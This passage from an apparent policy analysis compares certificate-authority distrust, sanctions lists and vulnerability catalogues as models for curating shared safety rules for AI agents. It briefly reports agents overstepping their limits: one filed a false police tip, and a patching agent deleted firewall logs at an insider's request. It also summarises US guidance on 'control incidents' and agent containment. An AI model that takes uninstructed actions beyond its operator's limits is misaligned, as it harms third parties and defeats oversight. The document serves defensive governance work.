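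eMudhra had issued no website certificates from the eight intermediates, so blocking them did not affect its customers. Removing the root above them did. eMudhra first estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026). The public incident record, Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), links to reports that two Indian government sites would not load. Indian officials called the effect limited and temporary, as IANS's *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory* (2026) reports.

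On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it was leaving the web certificate business. Chrome still trusted another eMudhra root, but decided to reject new certificates under it from 17 November. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that eMudhra's answers to questions about its handling of keys had not shown that the danger was limited to the eight known cases.

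| Authority | Time from discovery to distrust | Sites that relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | 1 day after the public report | had to switch within days |
| Symantec, 2017–18 | 15 months for older certificates, 21 for the rest | had to switch by the deadlines |
| Entrust, 2024 | about 8 months | could wait until their certificates expired |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | 2 months from the announcement | could wait until their certificates expired |
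| eMudhra's weak keys, 2026 | under 3 hours in Firefox | no site used them, but removing the root affected others |

The browser makers acted fastest when an attacker could impersonate any site, and more slowly when an authority had been careless but nobody had a usable false certificate. The authority's size also mattered, because dropping Symantec overnight would have broken a large part of the web. The gentler method, in which browsers reject an authority's new certificates but let its old ones expire, will become more effective as certificate lifetimes shorten. When Chrome stopped trusting an authority's new certificates in 2025, the old ones could last for up to 398 more days, but certificates issued from 2029 will last no more than 47 days.

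Root programmes explain these decisions much better than Google explained its listing of Immich. A certificate authority answers questions in a public record, and anyone can read the reasons for its removal. But it can appeal only to the browser maker that removed it. Google also has a conflict of interest, because it issues certificates through its own authority, Google Trust Services. Mozilla, which sells no certificates, also stopped trusting Entrust, so self-dealing is unlikely to explain Google's decision to do the same.

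### Certificate Transparency

DigiNotar's false certificates went unnoticed for weeks because the owners of the domains had no way to see them. Engineers at Google responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that works in five steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry, usually within a day.
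3. The authority includes the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that doesn't have enough of them.
5. Site owners, or services that work for them, search the logs for certificates that nobody requested.

The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but cannot secretly change or delete one. A log computes a hash of each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs repeatedly until a single hash represents the whole log. Changing an old entry would change that final hash, so it would no longer match the one outsiders have already recorded. The log needs to supply only about 30 hashes to prove that one certificate is among a billion.

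The researcher who exposed Symantec's certificates in 2017 found them in these logs. Chrome has required timestamps on all new certificates since 2018. In the eMudhra case, the logs contained no certificates issued with the weak keys, so browsers that require timestamps could not have accepted a forgery, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Much other software does not check for timestamps, and it is unknown whether anyone attacked that software.

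The timestamps also make deadlines harder to evade. After browser makers agreed to reject certificates that used an outdated hash function, the Chinese authority WoSign backdated new ones, as Tom's Hardware's *WoSign, StartCom Certificates Won't Work In Chrome 61 And Beyond* explains. When Chrome stops trusting an authority's new certificates, it now identifies them by the date from the log, which the authority cannot alter.

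Making information public does not guarantee that anyone will check it. Testing eMudhra's eight keys took less than a second, yet nobody is known to have reported them for 18 months.

### The European Union's rule for browsers

Root programmes are private, and most of the influential ones belong to American companies. The European Union has limited their discretion through its revised eIDAS regulation, which entered into force on 20 May 2024. The regulation requires browsers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates, which state the verified legal identity of a site's owner, and to display that identity clearly. Companies approved and supervised by an EU member state issue these certificates, and the regulation forbids additional mandatory requirements for them.

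A browser maker may still act against particular certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach. It must notify the European Commission and the national supervisor, which then investigates. If the supervisor decides that the certificates should keep their approved status, it asks the browser maker to end its measures against them.

In November 2023, more than 500 researchers signed an open letter against the draft. They warned that a government could get a certificate authority approved and use it to intercept encrypted traffic across the Union, and that browsers would have to wait for permission to remove that authority permanently. They also objected that browsers might be unable to require protections, such as Certificate Transparency, that are newer than the official standards.

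Earlier failures show that state supervision does not make a certificate authority safe. The Hacker News' *Google catches Indian Government Agency with Fake Digital Certificates* (2014) reports that a government agency in India issued false certificates for Google's sites in 2014, and that the national regulator revoked the agency's intermediate certificates within 24 hours. In 2015 China's internet registry, CNNIC, gave an Egyptian company the power to issue certificates for any site. Google (2015) compared this to a 2013 failure by ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency.

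The Union replied that the rule concerns how browsers display identity and leaves encryption to the browser makers. The final text has a recital (an explanatory passage that is not binding on its own) that preserves their freedom to secure web traffic as they think best. The Commission issued a statement to the same effect.

The technical standards now include a way to apply this interpretation. A site can present two linked certificates. The first is an ordinary certificate that secures the connection and must satisfy the browser's root programme, and the second is a state-approved certificate that only supplies the owner's name. Google and Mozilla began adding support for this to their browsers in 2025. A state-approved authority could not use the second certificate to intercept traffic, which addresses the researchers' main fear as long as everyone accepts this interpretation.

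The regulation would probably have allowed Mozilla to block eMudhra's keys in three hours, because the danger was specific and easy to prove. A case like Netlock's would be harder, because Google removed Netlock for a pattern of poor conduct, and a supervisor could reply that no identified certificate was unsafe. If websites used separate certificates for encryption and identity, Chrome could reject Netlock's encryption certificates and still display the names in its state-approved identity certificates.

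### How far agents can use the same model

The certificate system works partly because an authority answers the narrow question of whether an applicant controls a domain. A computer can check this in seconds, and an outsider can often prove that an authority got it wrong. Some questions about agents are similar, such as whether a software package came from a named publisher, or which company operates an agent visiting a website. Authorities could certify the answers, and agent vendors could decide which authorities to trust.

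Whether a connector is safe is a much wider question, and two competent reviewers may disagree about how much data the connector needs. A certificate could show who published the connector, but a malicious publisher could get one as easily as a phishing site does. An outside authority also cannot certify in advance what a user wants an agent to do.

The other condition is that a few companies enforce the decisions. Only four browser makers voted in 2025, and a website practically has to work in all of their browsers. The situation with agents is partly similar, because a few companies make the most widely used ones. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all refused connectors from a careless registry, most publishers would leave it. But many organisations build their own agents from open software and run their own hosts, and no vendor could make them refuse the same connectors.

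The eMudhra case shows that enforcement is weaker outside the browser. Apple's block protected Safari, Mail and apps that use its security framework. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* (2026) explains that command-line tools on a Mac, including `curl`, `git` and `python3`, could still accept the certificates until a later software update. Coding agents often use these tools. More than 20 other programs and operating systems, including Node.js and several versions of Linux, needed their own patches. An agent could therefore have trusted a forged site that its user's browser already blocked.

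Removing one root from those tools was not enough either, because Sectigo had also signed six of the eight intermediates and the tools could still trace those six to one of Sectigo's roots. Removing that root as well could have broken sites that had nothing to do with eMudhra. Agent registries would have the same problem if they accepted each other's approvals, because a vendor that dropped one registry might still admit that registry's bad connectors through another.

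Another advantage of certificates would be easier to reproduce. If browsers stop trusting a certificate authority, its customers can get equivalent certificates from another one, often within minutes, so browser makers can punish the authority without permanently harming those customers. Developers of harmless connectors would be protected in the same way if several independent registries could approve their work. If there were only one registry, a vendor would have to either tolerate the registry's mistakes or cut off everyone who depended on it, and would probably tolerate them for as long as browser makers tolerated Symantec's.

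## Regulator-specified policies

The European Union could overrule browser makers on certificates because a government can bind companies that never agreed to its rules. No vendor, volunteer project or standards body has that power over agents. Whether a regulator that uses it becomes the curator of a shared policy depends on what it specifies. After the false murder tip, for example, a regulator could have done any of the following:

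- set an outcome: fine any company whose agent files a false police report, and let companies decide how to prevent one
- require a procedure: make companies identify high-stakes recipients, test their approval checks and keep records
- issue the list: publish the addresses of official websites and order every host to get a person's approval before an agent submits anything to them

A regulator curates the policies only if it issues the list of rules itself. If it requires an outcome, each company writes its own rules or picks someone else's. If it requires a procedure, the company still chooses its rules, and inspectors check how it chose them.

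Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that requiring a procedure works best when firms differ too much for one rule to suit them all and regulators cannot easily measure the outcome. Overeager agents meet both conditions, because deleting a file may be right in one company and wrong in another, and much of the damage goes unnoticed. By contrast, the same rule on password-stealing packages suits everyone, and an inspector can easily test whether a host blocks them.

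### What governments have published about agents

Nearly all official texts on agents recommend procedures. In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. A summary by the law firm Covington, *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), highlights the advice to use deny-lists, "do-not-do" rules and constraints that nobody can override. The agencies also want agents to use only approved tools and versions. They warn that an outdated allow-list can give an agent too much access, but they supply neither an allow-list nor a deny-list.

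Some of the agencies' advice is almost specific enough to install as policy. In one example, an agent that installs security patches has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which is an "escalate" rule in ACS's terms. They also recommend that agents never change their own privileges, which is a "deny" rule. A curator could publish both rules for almost every deployment.

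Their advice on network egress (traffic that leaves the organisation's network) would be harder to share. They suggest human approval for it where errors would be serious. If a curator applied this to every connection, a coding agent would need approval each time it downloaded a package.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) "encouraged" organisations to adopt the guidance, so adoption is voluntary. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) repeats the advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet it opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where many tasks are risky and sensitive.

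In October, NIST, NSA and CISA addressed agents that exceed their instructions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for these systems. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal guidance on securing the sandboxes used in such tests. The agencies advise developers to restrict network access to a strict allow-list where possible. They also recommend that each developer write its own control policy, setting out responses to defined scenarios, and use software to enforce it automatically.

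The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. The definition excludes agents that obey an attacker's hidden text, because the attacker instructed them. It therefore covers the incidents that companies have most reason to conceal. The agencies ask makers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

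The false police tip would probably qualify, since the agencies' examples include unauthorised communication with outsiders. A strict allow-list would have kept the test agent off the police website unless the site was on the list. But voluntary practices give the police no right to be told. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that such practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

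Canada's AI safety institute has also published guidance on containing agents, written by researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes it as a playbook that organisations can adapt to their level of risk. *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (Kervin, 2026) reports that it covers how to restrict agents' access and limit the damage when something goes wrong. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends that its departments limit agents' permissions and have public servants authorise consequential actions. A government can require such rules for its own agents without passing a law, and can write them into supplier contracts.

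Singapore's framework for agents, published in January 2026, is voluntary, although companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do. It recommends "controlling access to whitelisted services", which Dumbris (2026), in *Three Independent Bodies, One Architecture*, reads as a ban on every service that nobody has approved. Dumbris also attributes "regulatory weight" to the framework and promotes MCPProxy, a product that blocks new connectors until an administrator approves them. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has a draft on agents, which is not binding. A finished Chinese standard is compulsory only if the government issues it as mandatory.

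The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, wrote its advice of 27 October 2026 for individuals. Hennis (2026), in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*, reports that the advice tells users to require confirmation before an agent sends, shares, deletes, pays or accepts terms, and to avoid choosing "always allow". It also advises against combining untrusted content, private data and the ability to act in one agent. This would make a good shared rule because a host could check the agent's list of tools for the combination before a task begins. But as Hennis points out, an ordinary email assistant has all three, and a curator who turned the advice into a ban would block a common use of agents.

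The AEPD also expects providers to offer a way to stop an agent immediately, a history of its activity, and confirmation for high-impact actions. Providers have a reason to meet these expectations because the AEPD can fine companies that break European data protection law.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts with legal force. Since February 2025 it has banned certain uses of AI, including manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. It also requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the Act's further duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until at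 least December 2027.

| Text | What it specifies | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance of May 2026 | procedures and a few specific rules | no |
| US practices of October 2026 | procedures | no |
| Canada's containment guidance | procedures | no |
| Singapore's framework | procedures | no |
| AEPD's advice | precautions for users and features for providers | no, but data protection law does |
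| EU AI Act | banned uses, and procedures for makers of powerful models | yes |

None of them contains a list of commands, packages or websites that every agent must refuse. Governments maintain such lists for other purposes, and one already applies to agents that spend money.

### The US sanctions list

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people, companies and other targets with whom Americans may not do business. A company that lets an agent pay suppliers must comply with the list, just as it would if an employee made the payments.

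Most entries begin with an executive order in which the president declares an emergency and sets criteria for listing, such as involvement in certain cyberattacks. OFAC's staff gather evidence that a target meets them, consult other departments and publish the name with identifying details. They give no warning, because the target would move its money. The entry takes effect at once, and anyone in the United States who holds the target's property must freeze it. The freeze also covers any company in which listed persons together own at least half, even if OFAC has not named it. An agent's host therefore needs ownership data as well as the list.

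A listed person can ask OFAC to reconsider by arguing that the evidence was too weak or that circumstances have changed. OFAC must reply in writing but has no deadline. The person can also go to court, though judges usually defer to the agency on national security, and some of the evidence may be secret.

Removing an entry from a regulator's list can take years. Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' deposits to hide where they came from, spent 31 months on the sanctions list of the US Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). OFAC added it on 8 August 2022, stating that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Several users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) a federal appeals court ruled that code nobody can own or change is not property that OFAC may block. OFAC removed the entry in March 2025.

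Companies went further than the listing required. GitHub took down Tornado Cash's source code the day OFAC listed the program, and restored it about five weeks later, after OFAC explained that Americans could still publish and study the code. Someone also sent small sums through Tornado Cash to celebrities' public accounts, and some financial services blocked accounts that had received such money. An attacker could similarly abuse a shared agent policy that blocked anyone who had been in contact with a listed target.

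The penalties encourage this caution. A company can be liable even if it did not know that it was dealing with a listed person. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty under most sanctions programmes was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was larger. Suppose an agent's purchase would benefit the company by $10. If the company expected the maximum penalty for a mistake, blocking the purchase would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the seller was listed exceeded:

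10 / 377,700 ≈ 1 in 38,000

Real penalties are usually much smaller, and OFAC lets many companies off with a warning. But even if the expected penalty were only 1% of the maximum, the threshold would be about 1 in 380, so the company would knowingly turn away hundreds of harmless sellers to avoid a single listed one.

The credit agency TransUnion sold a service that compared only first and last names with OFAC's list. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after TransUnion flagged his name as a potential match. *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. The US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose alerts TransUnion had sent to businesses could claim damages in federal court over those alerts. The problem was TransUnion's matching rather than OFAC's list, because TransUnion could have compared dates of birth as well. A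 regulator that issues a list for agents should therefore also specify what counts as a match.

### The catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, opened in November 2021, is narrower and easier to check. It lists the software flaws that federal civilian agencies must fix and the deadline for each. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy exists, such as an update from the vendor. Outsiders can often test whether a flaw is real, but testing a claim that someone secretly works for a hostile government is much harder.

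The directive behind the catalogue set default deadlines of two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones, and let CISA shorten them in an emergency. CISA has often allowed about three weeks, but in July 2025 it gave agencies only one day to fix a flaw in Citrix's NetScaler products, which many organisations use for remote access. If every agency waited until a three-week deadline, the formula for update latency implies that fixes could prevent at most about 50% of the activity from threats that last 30 days on average, even if CISA listed each flaw as soon as attackers began to use it.

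The deadlines do not bind private companies, although CISA urges them to use the catalogue. An agent's host could use the catalogue to stop the agent from installing software versions with listed flaws. The host would need to exempt security researchers and agents whose job is to reproduce a flaw before fixing it.

An entry normally stays after a fix is available, because some computers will still lack it. CISA can remove an entry that turns out to be wrong, but it has no formal appeal process like the one for sanctions. In December 2023 it dropped a supposed flaw in a D-Link router for lack of evidence, about 15 months after adding it. The maker of a listed product suffers less than a sanctioned company, since customers can keep using the product once they update it.

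Following the catalogue too mechanically can cause damage. In May 2022 CISA listed a Windows flaw, then withdrew the entry because Microsoft's update could cause login failures if agencies installed it on domain controllers, the servers that check users' identities. CISA restored the entry on 1 July with instructions for avoiding the problem. Before then, an agent that automatically installed every required update could have locked an agency's staff out. Companies can also rush to fix a listed flaw on an isolated computer while neglecting a more dangerous one that CISA has not listed.

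### What legal authority adds

Supporters of regulation can point out that these lists rest on powers granted by elected legislators, that they bind companies that would rather ignore them, and that the people affected can go to court.

The strongest of these arguments is that a regulator can bind every vendor. A vendor whose agent asks for approval before contacting the police may lose customers to a less careful rival. If the law requires every vendor's agent to ask, no vendor loses business by complying. The requirement also protects outsiders. A criminal could still run an agent built on open software without the rule, but most of the harm described so far came from companies that regulators can find and penalise.

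A policy's legitimacy depends on how the regulator makes it. A US agency usually has to publish a proposed binding rule and consider public comments before it adopts the final version. Agencies can issue voluntary guidance or add sanctions entries without this step. Guidance needs less scrutiny because nobody has to follow it, but a sanctions entry can cut someone off from the financial system the same day.

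Tornado Cash's users showed that the right to appeal is real, but they had to wait 31 months. Google lifted Immich's first wrongful Safe Browsing listing within days, although Immich had no legal right to an explanation. A regulator would do better to combine the court's independence with a short deadline for a first review.

### Expertise and speed

Regulators can be slow to decide what to require. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, NIST was to work with industry to include AI in standards and practices for incident response. On 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon were still discussing how to define an AI incident (*AI Incident Response*, 2026). Ten practices followed in October, 15 months after the plan, and they are not binding. A government can act much faster when it already has the legal power and only needs to choose a target.

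On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. In November The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not release details of how the government tests models. Without published criteria, companies cannot predict what would get a model withdrawn, and outsiders cannot check whether the government treats rival companies alike.

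### Politics and borders

A government can also use a sanctions list against people it disagrees with. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who had helped authorise arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The US government regarded the court's actions as an illegitimate threat to American and Israeli sovereignty, while the court called the sanctions an attack on its independence. Guillou told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. If agents checked every booking against the list, they could enforce such a decision within seconds, even where the local government opposed it.

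Two governments may even give a company opposite orders. An EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, including some against Iran. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli Iran, which was on the US Treasury's sanctions list. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply. However, courts must weigh the losses the company would suffer by disobeying the United States.

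A single worldwide rule pack could not satisfy both governments. Blocking the bank might put a German subscriber in breach of EU law, while not blocking it would put an American subscriber in breach of US law. The curator would have to publish separate versions, and each host would need to know which country's law applied. That can be difficult to determine when a French customer's agent runs on an American server and buys from a seller in Singapore.

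### The influence of regulated companies

Regulators depend on the companies they regulate for much of their evidence, because those companies have the logs. The American practices call for developers to report incidents, and the joint guidance recommends working with major AI developers to collect information about threats. A regulator that refused to consult these companies would write worse rules. But the companies can choose what to emphasise, and by Stigler's reasoning they will put far more effort into doing so than the owners of small websites will.

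Large companies may also support strict rules that burden their rivals. The October practices include drills, red-teaming (simulated attacks on the company's own controls) and work with external auditors. If making them compulsory cost every developer $2 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 20% for one that takes in $10 million. The smaller company might leave the market even if its agents were safer. The EU reduces this problem by placing its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the most capable ones, which it initially identifies by the amount of computation used to train them. But a small company can build an agent on someone else's model and give it access to a bank account, and the model's training computation does not measure how much damage that agent could do.

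## Dividing authority over one policy

Every possible curator does part of the work badly. A vendor sees incidents early but has a commercial reason to loosen its rules. A regulator can bind every vendor but may need more than a year to decide what to require. An obvious remedy is to divide the seven jobs among several curators: proposing, admitting, testing, distributing and removing rules, hearing appeals, and funding the work.

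Two jobs should go to different bodies when a single body would otherwise judge its own work. Appeals are the clearest case. Giving them to a separate body doesn't normally delay updates, because an appeal usually comes after a rule has taken effect. The appeal body must be able to remove entries, since otherwise its decisions would only be advisory.

Separating admission from distribution does more harm because the handover delays each entry. A six-hour delay would hardly matter for threats that last a month, but it would make a list of hour-long threats almost useless. For short-lived threats, one body should handle each entry from the first report to its delivery to hosts, and others should check it afterwards.

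Proposing and testing rules both benefit from many participants. Organisations see different incidents, and a rule that works on one company's tasks may fail on another's, as Gen Digital found with three of Lin's rules.

### Rules for combining sources

When several bodies write rules, a host will sometimes receive contradictory ones. For example, a company's policy may permit a connector that a community list blocks. The host needs a fixed way to resolve these conflicts.

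The simplest rule is that any "deny" wins, so the order in which policies are loaded makes no difference. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, note that the policy language Cedar works this way, whereas Open Policy Agent, the usual engine for Rego, relies on the loading order.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) extends the idea to limits and approvals. Its framework, AgentBound, consults three authorities: the permissions the user delegated to the agent, the owner's written rules, and a contract from the website describing what each action does and how risky it is. The strictest verdict applies, along with every limit and every required approval. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $200, the user's employer wants to approve anything over $100, and a shop requires confirmation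 of non-refundable orders. A non-refundable $150 purchase then needs both the employer's approval and the confirmation. The host blocks a $250 purchase even if the employer approves it, because an approval cannot extend what the user permitted.

A related rule lets local policies tighten a shared policy but not loosen it. Rampart applies the rule in reverse by stopping an outside policy from weakening the local one. *Internet-Draft APS* (2026), a proposal for agent "passports", applies the rule to agents that delegate work. Each handover can only narrow the agent's powers, including its budget and how long it may act. An agent with a budget of $1,000 could give a helper $300 but not $2,000.

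These rules treat every source as reliable. If some sources make frequent mistakes, the host can instead block a target only when enough lists agree.

### Three lists and a vote

Take three lists that each contain 60% of threats and wrongly include 1% of harmless targets, and assume that they make their decisions independently. If one listing is enough for a block, a threat gets through only when all three lists miss it:

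1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%

A harmless target escapes only when all three leave it out, so the share of false entries is 1 − 0.99³, or 3.0%. If the host requires two listings, it blocks a threat that appears on exactly two lists or on all three:

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8%

The same calculation for harmless targets gives 0.03%. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 100,000 targets, of which 100 are harmful.

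| Listings needed | Threats covered | False entries | Harmful targets blocked | Harmless targets blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a single list | 60% | 1% | 60 | 999 |
| Any one of three | 93.6% | 3.0% | 94 | 2,967 |
| Two of three | 64.8% | 0.03% | 65 | 30 |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.0001% | 22 | about 0 |

Requiring two listings is better than using a single list on both counts. Accepting one listing instead of two blocks about 29 more harmful targets and 2,937 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if a missed block does over 100 times as much damage as a false one. That may be true when an agent installs software but probably isn't when it reads a web page.

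A host could also ask a person to review any target with exactly one listing. But about 99 of every 100 reviews would concern a harmless target, and people who see that many false alarms soon approve everything.

Requiring two of the three lists to agree on a block makes it harder for a company to block a rival but easier to protect its own malicious connector. If one listing is enough, a company that controls one list can block a rival everywhere, whereas under the two-vote rule it needs two. If all three lists would otherwise include its malicious connector, the company must control all three to prevent a block under the one-listing rule, but only two under the two-vote rule. The two-vote rule also helps someone wrongly entered on two lists, because one successful appeal ends the block.

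### When the lists copy one another

All of these figures depend on the lists being independent. Suppose the second list adds every entry from the first to its own findings, while the third remains independent. Under the two-vote rule, coverage rises to 74.4%, but false entries rise about 34-fold, from 0.03% to 1.01%, because every mistake on the first list now has two votes. If the second and third lists only copied the first, all three voting rules would give the same result as a single list.

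Two lists may agree because both investigated a target or because one copied the other, and it is hard to tell which from outside. Each entry should therefore name whoever first collected the evidence, and the host should count those observers instead of the lists. Even separate observers may share a weakness. If all three use the same scanner, they will miss the same attacks, and the 93.6% figure will be too high.

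Real threat feeds often have the opposite problem, because they overlap so little that few entries would get a second vote. If three independent lists each covered 10% of threats, accepting entries that appear on any list would cover 27.1% of threats, while requiring at least two lists to agree would cover 2.8%. Voting suits mature lists of widely visible targets, such as popular packages, much better than reports of new attacks.

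### Adding to a higher authority's rules

If any "deny" is final, nobody can make an exception. Joshi and colleagues describe an organisation that forbids agents to export regulated data. One project may have a good reason to export a dataset, and a legal order may require exporting another. The organisation would have to rewrite its general ban for each exception.

In their system, AgenticRei, a policy author can state that one named rule outranks another. The export ban stays in force, but a permission outranks it only if the agent presents a credential from the compliance authority named in the policy. Their prototype simulates the cryptographic check on the credential rather than performing it.

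This works when the higher authority itself has written the exception. Joshi and colleagues consider it an open problem how to let a lower authority extend a higher one's rules without letting it override them. *Internet-Draft APS* covers how an agent's powers are narrowed but leaves the detailed rules for charters and approval policies to companion documents.

The problem is hard because an addition can loosen a rule without contradicting it. In one of the AgenticRei examples, a payments agent must report certain large transactions to the US Treasury unless the customer belongs to a class of exempt persons. A branch office that adds a customer to this class removes the duty to report that customer's transactions, even though it has only supplied a fact. The shared ban on emailing outside recipients has the same weakness, since a company that lists a contractor's domain as internal lets its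 agents send files there.

Comparing what two versions of a policy do is therefore safer than comparing their wording. Before accepting an addition, software could run the old and new versions on the same recorded actions and refer the change to the higher authority if the new version treated any action more leniently. This test could miss a loosened rule if none of the recorded actions triggered it. The policy language Cedar is restricted enough for software to prove that new rules permit nothing the old ones forbade, but such a proof could still miss a change to the list of exempt customers.

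A workable division of authority would help with what Joshi and colleagues call authority creep. Financial firms introduce an agent to support human decisions, then gradually drop confirmations and raise the limit on what it may do alone. The agent ends up with far more power than the people who wrote its rules intended, although nobody decided to give it that power. If the limit were part of the shared policy, raising it would need the higher authority's approval.

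### Safeguards for a rule pack

A company that takes rules from several bodies cannot supervise each of them closely. It can insist that every rule pack carry certain safeguards.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A digital signature on each release | an attacker replaces the pack on its way to the host | a thief with the curator's key can sign anything |
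| Staged release | a mistaken rule stops work everywhere at once | a small first group may not reveal a rare mistake |
| Expiry dates on entries | an entry outlives the threat | protection lapses if the curator stops work |
| A public change log | the curator quietly loosens a rule | nobody reads the log |
| An outside appeal panel | the curator judges complaints about itself | owners who don't know they are listed never appeal |

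A signature shows where a pack came from but not whether it is current. An attacker could keep serving last month's pack, with its valid signature, so the host never receives the newest rules. The pack as a whole therefore needs an expiry date too, after which the host warns its operator. Requiring signatures from two maintainers would protect against one stolen key, but a project with a single maintainer cannot do this.

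Staged release works best against large errors. In the earlier example of a million agents making 200 tool calls a day each, suppose the curator first tries a new rule on 1% of them for ten minutes. Those agents would make about 13,900 calls in that time. A rule that blocked every web address, like Google's mistaken entry in 2009, would be obvious at once. A rule that wrongly blocked one call in 100,000 would probably cause no wrong blocks during the trial, but 2,000 a day after full release.

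A change log is more useful if outsiders can comment before a change takes effect. *AGP*, a small draft specification for governing agents, allows two weeks for comments on substantive changes to its text and four weeks for changes that would break existing software. Updates to lists of phishing pages cannot wait that long, but an append-only log like those used in Certificate Transparency at least prevents the curator from hiding a change afterwards.

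An appeal panel also needs to know which rules a host applied. AgentBound creates a signed receipt for each action, containing the proposed action, the exact version of every policy involved, each authority's judgement and the outcome. Kaul and colleagues intend the receipt to let auditors repeat the decision without trusting the company that made it. A panel could use the receipt to tell whether a false block came from the shared rule or from a company's own addition.

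### What services can ask of agents

An agent's actions also affect the services that receive them, such as shops and tax offices. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, reports that objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% in one Dutch municipality after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. The municipality may need to limit the volume, but a complete ban would also stop residents with valid objections.

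Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, recommends that a service check who runs an agent and what its user has permitted, then apply its own limits, such as a spending cap. If the service refuses, it should give a reason. If it accepts, the user should get a receipt they can use to challenge the result.

An agent that works through the user's own browser may look exactly like the user to a service. The service therefore has to apply its most important limits to actions, whether a person or an agent performs them. Bans on agents mainly affect those that identify themselves, which gives developers a reason to build agents that don't.

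### Amazon's block of Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on 20 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's conditions of use.

Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use stored passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Amazon also objected that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Its spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which they said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

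In a related case, a district court had barred the shopping agent in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, from Amazon's site. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban, holding that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under federal and Californian computer-access laws (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). It left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

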